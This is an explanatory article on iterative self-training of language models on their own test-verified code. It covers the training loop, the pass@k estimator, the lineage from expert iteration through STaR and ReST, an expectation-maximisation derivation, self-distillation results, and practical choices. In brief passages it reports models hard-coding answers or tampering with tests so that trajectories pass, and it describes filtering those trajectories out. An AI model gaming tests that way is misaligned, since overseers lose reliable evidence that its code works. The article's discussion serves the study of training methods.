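# Iterative self-training on verified code: what models learn, and what goes wrong, over repeated rounds

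## What is iterative self-training on verified code?

Iterative self-training on verified code is a way to improve a language model's programming by training it on programs it has written itself. The model attempts each programming problem in a collection many times. An automatic check, most often a set of tests, separates the attempts that work from those that don't. Further training on the working attempts produces a new model, which attempts the problems in the next round. The method is appealing mainly because people supply the problems and the check but not the solutions. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe the supply of good human-written data as a significant bottleneck, and this method needs much less of it.

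A language model generates text by sampling one small piece at a time from a probability distribution, so a hundred requests for the same function can produce a hundred different programs, some right and some wrong. The method depends on this variety. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is used here to make programs like the working ones more probable. A unit test runs code on one input and compares the result with a known right answer. In formal verification, a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every possible input, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms each step. A proof is much stronger evidence than a handful of tests, but it requires a precise specification, which most everyday programs lack.

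### The loop

The procedure takes a set of problems, a starting model, a verifier, a number N of samples per problem, and a number R of rounds. The starting model, or round-zero model, may already have had some supervised training. The verifier accepts or rejects programs, and can be a set of unit tests, an interpreter, a proof checker or another trained model.

1. Sample N programs for each problem from the current model (in the first round, the round-zero model).
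2. Run the verifier on every program and throw away those that fail.
3. Pair each surviving program with its problem. These pairs are the accepted set.
4. Fine-tune on the accepted set.
5. Put the resulting model in place of the current one and return to step 1, until R rounds are complete.

Steps 1 to 4 make up one round. In the plain version, the problems and the verifier stay the same in every round, and the accepted set changes only because the model does. In step 4, some groups fine-tune the latest model, while others fine-tune the original model each time and use the latest one only to generate training data.

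### One problem, one round

HumanEval is a set of 164 short, hand-written Python problems with unit tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it with Codex, an early OpenAI code model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It is meant for testing models, and training on it would spoil it as a test, but one of its problems is a useful example. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the answer is 5 + 7 = 12, and the 1 is left out because it is at position 3.

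Suppose the model's samples include this program:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst)
               if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

It returns 12, passes the other tests too, and goes into the accepted set. Another sample forgets about positions:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)
```

This program returns 13, so the verifier rejects it. It is half right, but the loop gives no partial credit, so the next model isn't trained on any of it.

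The verifier can also be wrong. HumanEval's description of this task includes three example lists, with answers 12, 9 and 0. If those were the only tests, a program that hard-coded the three answers would pass. Accepting a wrong program like this is called a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is called a false negative.

Chen and colleagues report that a single sample from their 12-billion-parameter Codex has a 0.17 chance of passing the tests for the odd-numbers problem. Ten samples would therefore contain 1.7 working programs on average, and at least one about 84% of the time. The chance is 0.9 for adding one to every element of a list, and 0.005 for undoing a scrambling of letters in groups of three. With a hundred samples for each problem, the expected number of accepted programs is 90 for the list problem, 17 for the odd-numbers problem and 0.5 for the unscrambling problem.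 The list problem, which the model hardly needs to practise, would then fill more than 80% of the accepted set, while the unscrambling problem would more often than not contribute nothing. The odd-numbers problem belongs to the frontier, the problems that the current model solves sometimes but not reliably.

Small changes in a low success rate matter a lot here. If a round of training raised the model's chance of solving the hard problem in one sample from 0.005 to 0.02 (a made-up figure), the chance of getting at least one working program in a hundred new samples would rise from 39% to 87%.

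### Measuring with pass@k

Code models are usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs solves a problem, averaged over problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The gap comes from problems for which the model can produce a working program but usually doesn't, and self-training uses those working programs as training data.

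The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k programs per problem and see if any passes, but the result jumps around a lot from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their case, with k no larger than 100), count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The reasoning is short. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k programs from the n samples, and C(n−c, k) of these picks contain only failures. The ratio is thus the chance that a random pick of k contains no working program, and one minus the ratio is the chance that it contains at least one.

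If two of ten samples pass, then n = 10 and c = 2. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.2 here.

Chen and colleagues show that the formula above gives the correct pass@5 when averaged over many repetitions. A simpler method treats 0.2 as the true pass chance and computes 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, which gives 0.67, but they show that this method is biased and comes out too low on average. Either method can miss on a single draw. If the true chance is 0.17, as for the odd-numbers problem, the correct pass@5 is about 0.61, so the simpler method happens to be closer on this draw.

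"Solves" in pass@k means "passes the tests", so any false positives among the tests count as successes in the score as well.

### From expert iteration to ReST

The loop descends from expert iteration, a method for training a model to imitate a stronger search procedure. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gave the method its name and applied it to the board game Hex. The apprentice was a neural network that picked a move at once, and the expert was a slower tree search that simulated thousands of continuations before choosing one. In each iteration, the network played against itself to produce positions, the search found a good move for each position, and the network trained to imitate those moves. The search then used the improved network to guide its next simulations.

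Using the network to guide the search helped a great deal. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, although consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. Anthony and colleagues also point out that the speed of learning is limited, because in any one iteration the apprentice can gain at most the margin by which the expert is better. How much of that margin it gains depends on how well it imitates the expert.

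Most work on code doesn't use tree search. Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), in *CodeIt*, observe that recent versions of expert iteration replace the compute-intensive expert with sampling from the language model and keeping the samples that score well. The "expert" is then the model plus many tries and a verifier, and its margin over the model is the difference between pass@N and pass@1. This is simpler and takes less compute, but this expert does no planning. It only finds programs that the model already writes occasionally, so it provides almost no training data on problems the model almost never solves.

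Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, brought the idea to step-by-step reasoning in language models. They had questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. Their model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. They used an answer key instead of tree search, keeping the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning and repeated the process until progress stopped. GPT-J initially scored below 1% on two-digit addition. After sixteen iterations, its overall accuracy on addition of numbers with up to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning steps.

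Without hints, STaR stalls because questions the model never gets right yield no training data. STaR's remedy is to show the model the correct answer, have it generate reasoning that leads to that answer, and then train on the reasoning as though the model had seen no hint. Singh and colleagues later tried this and reported many more false positives, which are solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. This is unsurprising, since the check looks only at the answer, which the model has already seen.

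STaR took one answer per question, the model's most probable one. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, instead ran a single round with a hundred random samples per question. They called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They kept one correct solution for each distinct sequence of equations, so that near-copies did not dominate the training data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version did not improve. It got about 89 of its hundred samples right on the average training question, but these contained fewer than three distinct solutions, which left the model little to learn from.

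Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, brought back the repeated rounds and added a loop inside each one. A "Grow" step samples a large batch of outputs. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on outputs from that batch, each with a higher acceptance threshold than the last, so one compute-intensive round of sampling supplies several rounds of training. The task was machine translation, with a trained model as the verifier that scored each translation. On the German–English task, a second Grow step with its Improve steps raised the average score by 5.3 points over the first.

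A rising threshold makes no sense when the verifier only returns pass or fail, so Singh and colleagues dropped it. They also went back to fine-tuning the original model in each round. They applied the resulting method, ReST-EM, to competition mathematics and Python problems. Of the methods in this lineage, ReST-EM is the closest to the five steps above.

### How the loop differs from online reinforcement learning

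Reinforcement learning covers methods that train a model on a score for its own behaviour, and iterative self-training is arguably one of them. Online reinforcement learning also uses problems, samples and a verifier, but it samples from the current model, updates it continually, and learns from failures as well as successes.

The simpler difference is timing. In the loop, one frozen model writes the whole batch for a round, and training starts when the batch is complete. This makes the computing easier to organise and lets people inspect the accepted set before training. But the data grows stale, because by the end of fine-tuning the model is no longer the one that wrote the programs. Online methods put effort into avoiding this. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes separate machines for sampling and training, with updated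 parameters reaching the sampling machines even in the middle of an attempt.

The loop ignores failed samples, while a common online approach trains against them. In the earlier example, two of the ten samples pass. The online approach subtracts the group's average score, 0.2, from each sample's score, so each passing program gets a weight of +0.8 and each failing one gets −0.2. Training then makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable. The loop gives passing programs a weight of 1 and failing ones 0. If all ten samples pass, the online approach gives each a weight of zero and the problem drops out of the update, while the loop adds all ten programs to the accepted set. If all ten fail, neither method learns anything from the problem.

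The loop usually learns only from successes, but some versions also learn from failures. CodeIt, which Butt and colleagues applied to the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark, keeps programs that produce the wrong output grid. It changes the puzzle so that this output is the correct answer, then trains the model on the program as a solution to the new puzzle. CodeIt solved 59 of 400 evaluation puzzles this way.

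Gulcehre and colleagues compared the two approaches on German–English translation. ReST with one Grow step and four Improve steps reached an average score of 77.8. PPO, a standard online method, reached 71.6 with a similar amount of training data, barely above the 70.9 of ordinary supervised training. But the comparison covers only one translation task, and the same trained model did both the filtering and the scoring, so it is weak evidence about programs with tests. Developers of code models have since mostly used online methods.

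### What recent code models use

Recent code models work as agents that read files, run commands and edit whole repositories over dozens of steps. Each sample is then a trajectory, the full record of one attempt, and the verifier usually runs the repository's tests at the end.

Technical reports from 2026 tend to describe filtered fine-tuning followed by online reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), separate expert models for coding, mathematics and other fields each go through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, an online method built on the group comparison above. Distillation then merges the experts by training one model to match their outputs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence. Its fine-tuning data includes trajectories that passed an execution check, and reinforcement learning on unit tests and repository tasks follows,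 though the web development expert trains only on filtered trajectories. Composer 2 gets a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning in which no problem appears twice.

The same tasks can be used for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a large collection of repository tasks with pass/fail scripts, used first to select trajectories for fine-tuning and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a multilingual repair benchmark from about 32% to 42%. Reinforcement learning alone can also improve a strong starting model a good deal. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code using only reinforcement learning, in one pass over 1,700 tasks.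 Its pass@1 rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%.

Filtering has since grown more elaborate. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient". Its pipeline also scores the model's process and removes trajectories in which the model hard-coded answers or tampered with tests. Like STaR, the pipeline uses hints. On tasks the model had never solved, hints about what to inspect, without the solution, raised the pass rate to roughly 20%. The team then had the model regenerate each successful attempt without the hint and kept only those that still passed verification.

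A stronger model wrote much of this filtered data, so training on it is not self-training in the strict sense. Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters, learned in an earlier training stage from trajectories by a 480-billion-parameter teacher. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on programs that a frontier in-house model had written and graded raised Qwen 3.6 Turbo's score from 11.41 to 23.52. Fine-tuning on an equally large random sample from the same pool, with only rule-based filtering, brought the score to within 1.91 points of that. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model's work, with little from the grading.

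## Why does a model improve by training on its own accepted programs?

Training on accepted programs can improve the model that wrote them because the verifier adds information about which programs work, so training can raise the probability of those programs only. Singh and colleagues formalise this by deriving ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The method alternates between using the current model to estimate the hidden part, which here is the working program, and refitting the model to that estimate.

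### The update as expectation-maximisation

Let x stand for a problem, y for a program, and p(y|x) for the probability that the current model writes y when given x. The verifier's verdict is r(x,y), which is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one. The chance that a single sample passes is then

S(x) = Σ_y r(x,y) p(y|x)

where Σ_y means a sum over all possible programs. Training should raise S(x) or, equivalently, its logarithm. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are far too many possible programs. Expectation-maximisation therefore works with a lower bound. Take any probability distribution q(y|x) over programs. Then

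log S(x) ≥ Σ_y q(y|x) log [ r(x,y) p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

This holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). If q gives any probability to a rejected program, the right-hand side contains log 0 and is minus infinity. If q gives probability only to accepted programs, r is 1 for all of them and the right-hand side becomes −KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y|x) log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are identical.

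The generate step keeps the model fixed and picks the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The best choice is

q(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) p(y|x)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by S(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This choice removes the rejected programs and multiplies the probability of every accepted one by the same factor, 1/S(x). For the odd-numbers problem, which Codex solves with a chance of 0.17, the factor is about 5.9. For the unscrambling problem, at 0.005, it is 200. Putting this q into the bound gives exactly log S(x), so no slack remains. Sampling from q is also easy: sample from the model and throw away whatever the verifier rejects.

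The retraining step keeps q fixed and looks for a new model p′ that raises the bound. Only one part of the bound depends on p′, so training maximises

Σ_y q(y|x) log p′(y|x)

added up over the problems. This is weighted maximum likelihood, which makes the programs in the data as probable as possible and counts each in proportion to its weight. With the loop's weights of 1 and 0, it is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted set.

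Together, the two steps guarantee that log S(x), summed over the training problems, doesn't fall, provided that samples are unlimited and optimisation succeeds. The summed bound starts equal to the old model's total, retraining raises it or leaves it unchanged, and the new model's total is at least as high as the bound. The guarantee doesn't cover problems outside the training set.

The derivation weights every problem equally, whereas easy problems dominate a real accepted set. Singh and colleagues reduce this imbalance somewhat by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. Without such a cap, the first small step of retraining moves the model, on average, in the same direction as the most basic reinforcement-learning update for raising the mean pass rate. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), summarising work by Qin and Springenberg, describes fine-tuning as optimising a lower bound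 on the reinforcement-learning objective. This bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that generated the samples. Fresh samples tighten it again, which is one argument for working in rounds.

Leaving out the failures also keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective has an upper limit when a model trains on successes alone, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. A method that also pushes down the log-probabilities of failures has to guard against them falling without limit.

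### What a second round can add

With unlimited sampling and a perfect fit, the new model after one round would be q, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model. Of all distributions that produce only valid outputs, q is the closest to the round-zero model in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It would pass every time on every training problem that the round-zero model had any chance of solving.

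A second round on the same problems would then change nothing, because the verifier would accept every program and the accepted set would have the same distribution as before. Multiplying by r twice is the same as multiplying by it once, since r is always 0 or 1.

This argument depends on the hard pass/fail rule. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a softer rule, under which a higher reward makes a sample more likely to be selected but does not guarantee it. Under that rule, the distribution keeps changing from round to round and stops only when all the probability is on a single reward level.

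With a pass/fail verifier, later rounds can improve the model only because real training falls short of the ideal. One shortfall is that samples are finite. When a hundred samples contain no working program for the unscrambling problem, another round gives the model another chance to find one, but so would a larger first batch. Another shortfall is that fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit. Suppose, for illustration, that each round closed half the gap to a 100% pass rate. The pass rate on the odd-numbers problem would then go from 17% to about 59% and then 79%. Training longer in the first round might achieve much the same, but with a greater risk of memorising the training programs.

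Transfer between problems is a better reason to run more rounds. The same parameters produce every program, so training on solved problems can raise the success rate on unsolved ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and draws 8 samples per round, the chance of at least one accepted program is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5%, the chance in the next round is 1 − 0.95^8, or 33.7%. With a thousand such problems, about 77 would contribute to the accepted set in the first round and 337 in the second. The round-zero model would need 41 samples per problem to reach 337. The newly solved problems then supply training data that the first round mostly lacked, which may help the model solve harder problems.

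The derivation does not guarantee the rise from 1% to 5%. Transfer can also hurt: if training on other problems halved the rate to 0.5%, the chance would drop to 3.9%. Only experiments can show how a network generalises. Singh and colleagues got a clear improvement on test problems from a single round on only 1,000 competition mathematics questions, so some transfer does occur. Their gains were largest on questions that the original model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and smaller on those below 25%, where transfer would be most useful. They also found that one round with three times as many samples scored 40.3%, slightly less than the 41.9% from three rounds.

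### Training without the verifier

So far, the verifier has supplied all the new information. An obvious test is to take it away and train on everything the model writes. In the ideal case, this should do nothing. Write ∇ for the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases a quantity fastest. The average update from unfiltered samples is

Σ_y p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_y ∇ p(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

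The probabilities always add up to one, so the pushes towards different programs cancel on average. Individual samples still add noise, but they don't move the model in any consistent direction.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple nevertheless reported large gains from unfiltered training in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (April 2026). They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They ran no tests and discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs. They then fine-tuned each model on its own output, in a single round. They call this method simple self-distillation.

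The table shows their percentage scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent competitive-programming problems. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before answering, while "instruct" models answer more directly.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
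| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

A gain of 2.1 points on 131 problems amounts to fewer than three problems, so the smallest improvements don't mean much. On an older set of 374 problems, Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking each gained only 0.8 points. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's gain of 8.5 points on the older set is much harder to dismiss, and its pass@1 on the hard problems of the newer set rose from 18.3% to 33.6%.

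The training samples did not exactly follow the model's own probabilities, because two common settings changed how it picked each token, or small piece of text. Temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 exaggerates their differences. Truncation discards unlikely tokens. Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote its training samples at a temperature of 1.6, with its choices limited to the 20 most probable tokens and then to the smallest top group of those that held 80% of the probability. Fine-tuning then pulled the model towards this altered distribution, so the average update was no longer zero.

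Zhang and colleagues argue that the change suits code because code has two kinds of position. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a little probability. At a "fork", such as the start of a function body, several continuations could lead to working programs. Sampling at a low temperature reduces mistakes at locks but makes the model choose the same continuation each time it reaches a given fork, while a high temperature makes it try more continuations but also make more mistakes at locks.

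Truncation affects locks and forks differently. At a lock, perhaps one or two tokens survive, and training lowers the probability of all the others. At a fork, several tokens survive, and the high temperature makes their probabilities more equal. The loss at one position has a separate term for each effect. The first is −log m, where m is the probability that the model in training gives to the surviving tokens, and it shrinks only as the discarded tokens lose probability. The second measures the mismatch among the survivors.

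Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which success requires passing one fork and then three locks. Before training, the correct token at each lock has a probability of 75%, so plain sampling passes all three 42% of the time. Training raises these figures to 94.8% and 85%. Sampling can then use a higher temperature, which helps at the fork, with less risk of failing at the locks. With the best temperature for each model, overall success rises from 8.3% to 13.8%.

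Better sampling settings alone don't explain the gain. Across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and its best score was still 11.8 points below the trained model's. A single temperature applies to locks and forks alike, whereas training can change them separately.

One control experiment used training data sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many of the others turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on this data still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%, so correct programs are very unlikely to be the main cause of the gain.

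But the lock-and-fork theory doesn't fully account for this result. Without truncation, a perfectly fitted model would behave exactly like the original at a higher temperature, and no temperature in the sweep brought the original above 43.5%. Unless the sweep missed the right temperature, some of the improvement must have come from imperfect fitting.

These results make any experiment with a verifier harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so their training changed the token distribution as well as filtering programs. A second round would therefore still change the model, even with unlimited samples and a perfect fit. If two equally correct tokens start with odds of 2 to 1, one round at a temperature of 0.7 makes the odds 2.7 to 1, and a second makes them 4.1 to 1.

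The Apple experiments leave open how much verification would have helped, because the main ones compare trained models with untrained ones and include no model trained only on passing programs. Lee and Liang (2026) compared filtered with unfiltered training in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They repeatedly prompted Qwen3-4B to check its own solutions, without running tests, and kept only those that passed every check. Unfiltered training lowered the model's scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, while their final filtered recipe raised them from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%.

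Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which exaggerates differences between token probabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 for their 4-billion-parameter instruct model. This may be why unfiltered training hurt in the first case and helped in the second. But the model versions, problems and training settings also differed, and Llama gained 3.5 points in the Apple experiments at a temperature of 0.8.

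Outside code, changing the token distribution can leave accuracy nearly unchanged. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran five rounds of unfiltered self-training on trivia questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test went from 57.3% to 56.7%, while its confidence rose. Its output also became less varied, mostly because it trained on each answer twice, and truncation caused the rest. With exact samples and a single pass, variety stayed flat, as the zero-average argument predicts, but they ran this version only once.

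Repeated passes over the data may also matter in the Apple experiments. The instruct models trained for 2,500 steps with 32 sequences per step, or about eight passes if each sequence holds one solution. The thinking models, which generally gained less, trained for only 300 steps.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a more general theory of how a model can improve without outside feedback. Such training can't create information that the model lacks, so it has to make information already in the model easier to reach. They start from the premise that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. They use "sharpening" to mean training that moves probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. In their theorems, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer.

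Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable program. Suppose a program has only two tokens. The model starts with A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two endings, so each of those programs has a probability of 30%. It starts with B 40% of the time and then chooses one particular ending 90% of the time, which gives that program a probability of 36%. Choosing the most probable token at each step leads to A, even though the most probable program starts with B. This can't happen if one program has more than half of the total probability, so training doesn't have to raise a program's probability to 100% for this method to find it.

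The fine-tuning method that Huang and colleagues analyse closely resembles one round of the loop. It samples N answers per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on it. The cost depends on coverage, which they measure as

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(best answer | x)

where the "best answer" is the model's most probable one. Prompts with poor coverage dominate this average. If the best answer has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that works only by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Fine-tuning on the best of N samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can escape it, but only under further assumptions about the structure of the model.

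Their training experiments were small and included no code. In four combinations of model and reasoning task, training on the best of 50 samples raised accuracy by 1.8% to 19.2% relative to the untrained model choosing the most probable token at each step. These figures use the best checkpoint from each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

A verifier that runs tests can add information because its verdicts come from outside the model, so the loop is not limited to programs the model would have scored highly anyway. Coverage matters just as much, because a problem with pass rate S(x) takes 1/S(x) samples on average to yield one accepted program.

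If the loop works mainly by amplification, making the model more likely to write solutions it could already reach by chance, then pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k for large k. Singh and colleagues found that their trained model beat the original at every k they tested, usually by the widest margin at k = 1. The contrast is clearer in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), on predicting the products of chemical reactions. Self-training added about 13 points to single-sample accuracy but only about 4 to the share of reactions solved at least once in nine samples. For code, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) examines four tasks that the starting model never solved in 32 attempts. It finds that the starting model can reach solutions to these tasks, but rarely, needing 25 to 35 draws to match one draw from the trained model.

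Simple self-distillation fits this pattern less well. For all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1, as one would expect if training had made the models try more varied approaches. But five samples is a small number, and the original models might have found the same solutions with many more.

Other methods change how the model produces its attempts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), models that revised their answers using a verifier's feedback mostly did better than models that used the same compute to pick the best of many independent answers. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on its own written explanations, not on programs. The model attempted repository tasks, saw the available test feedback, and then explained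 what had gone right or wrong. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. In separate runs on single tasks, the model reached success rates of 1.75% and 3.29% on two tasks where all 64 of its initial attempts had failed.

Failing a task 64 times before training is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve it, so solving it afterward may not mean the model learned something new. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time. The same problem affects *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a model trained without answer labels on competition mathematics solved problems it had never solved in 32 attempts.

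*Phantom Gains* (2026) uses a stricter test, drawing 1,408 samples from the untrained model for each competition mathematics problem. If none of those samples is correct, the model's true success rate on that problem is unlikely to be above about 0.2%. In matched runs that differed only in the source of the correctness filter, self-training significantly raised the success rate on zero to two of the problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while an external teacher did so on eight to eleven. On the problems that the untrained model had never solved, no self-trained model got more than one correct answer in 128 attempts.

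## How is each round run, and which choices matter?

Anyone running the loop has to decide how many programs to sample and keep, which model to retrain, whether to reuse old data, and what to do with programs that fail. Papers usually report their settings but seldom test alternatives, so the evidence on most of these choices comes from one or two experiments.

### ReST-EM on Python problems

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests. They used only the introductory level, which has 2,342 training problems, and trained two of Google's models: PaLM 2-S*, a code model, and the larger PaLM 2-L. In each round, the current model was given a few worked examples in its prompt and wrote 64 programs per problem. They kept at most ten passing programs per problem and fine-tuned the original model on them until its score on a validation set stopped improving.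 They tested the result on separate APPS problems and on HumanEval, which they had not used for training.

The APPS test score rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L. Most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, even though success on the training problems kept rising. With 7,500 competition mathematics questions, the same method still improved slightly in its third round.

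A model that improves on its training problems but gets worse on new ones is probably overfitting, as Singh and colleagues suspect. APPS gave them about a third as many problems as the mathematics set, but they varied the number of training problems only for mathematics, so the explanation is untested for code. Weak tests may have contributed. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports about five tests per APPS training problem, and a wrong program can pass five tests.

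Training on the models' own programs worked substantially better than training on human-written solutions, especially for PaLM 2-L. In mathematics, the model's own solutions worked better even when both training sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions, so the number of solutions can't be the whole reason. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions are closer to what it already tends to write.

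### How many programs to sample and keep

Extra samples mostly help with hard problems. For GenX, Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled 40 programs for each introductory APPS problem, 80 for each interview-level problem and 160 for each competition-level problem. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one working program is 18% with 40 samples and 55% with 160. On an easy problem, 40 samples would already include many working programs, so more would add little.

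The compute needed for each sample limits how many can be drawn in a round. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single round in which an agent that repairs software repositories made ten attempts per task. This produced 6,548 passing trajectories, and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 11% to 20%. Short programs take much less compute to sample. SOAR, the method in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), writes Python programs to solve ARC puzzles and drew 6,000 programs per puzzle in every round. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second.

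Teams often sample at a higher temperature when collecting training data than when testing. Wang, Liu and colleagues used 0.8 to collect programs and 0.6 to test the model, and Butt and colleagues used 0.95 to collect programs for CodeIt. Every failure lowers a test score, but a failure during collection only uses up some computing, and an unusual program that works is more useful as training data than another copy of a common one. Temperature also directly affects the next model, as the Apple experiments showed, so changing it between runs changes more than the number of accepted programs.

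Lowering the cap on accepted programs per problem gives hard problems a larger share of the training data. In the earlier example with three HumanEval problems, the hardest one supplies about 0.5% of the accepted programs with no cap, about 2% with a cap of ten, and about 11% with a cap of two. However, the cap of two leaves far less data. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid this trade-off by keeping all the distinct correct programs and picking one at random each time a problem comes up in training. This gives every problem the same weight, as in the expectation-maximisation derivation, while still showing the model different solutions.

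A cap requires a rule for choosing which passing programs to keep. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on an agent that writes code to answer questions about the weather, keeps at most two trajectories per question, favoring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter length. The work on repository agents above instead keeps passing trajectories that contain formatting errors but excludes the turns that caused them from the training loss, so the model learns from the rest of the attempt without learning to repeat the mistake.

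### Restarting or continuing

If a team restarts from the original model in each round, gains from earlier rounds carry over only through the training data. This limits drift (unintended change that builds up over rounds) because each model is only one fine-tuning run away from the original, but the team has to teach each new model the same things again.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model each round with continuing from the latest one, using PaLM 2-S* trained on APPS. Scores on APPS were similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval. This suggests that continuing specialises a model more in its training problems without making it better at them. It is the most direct evidence on the question, though it comes from one model and one training set.

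Several later projects also restart. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) describes seven rounds in which the generating model restarts from the base model each time, to stop biases from accumulating and keep its estimates of difficulty stable.

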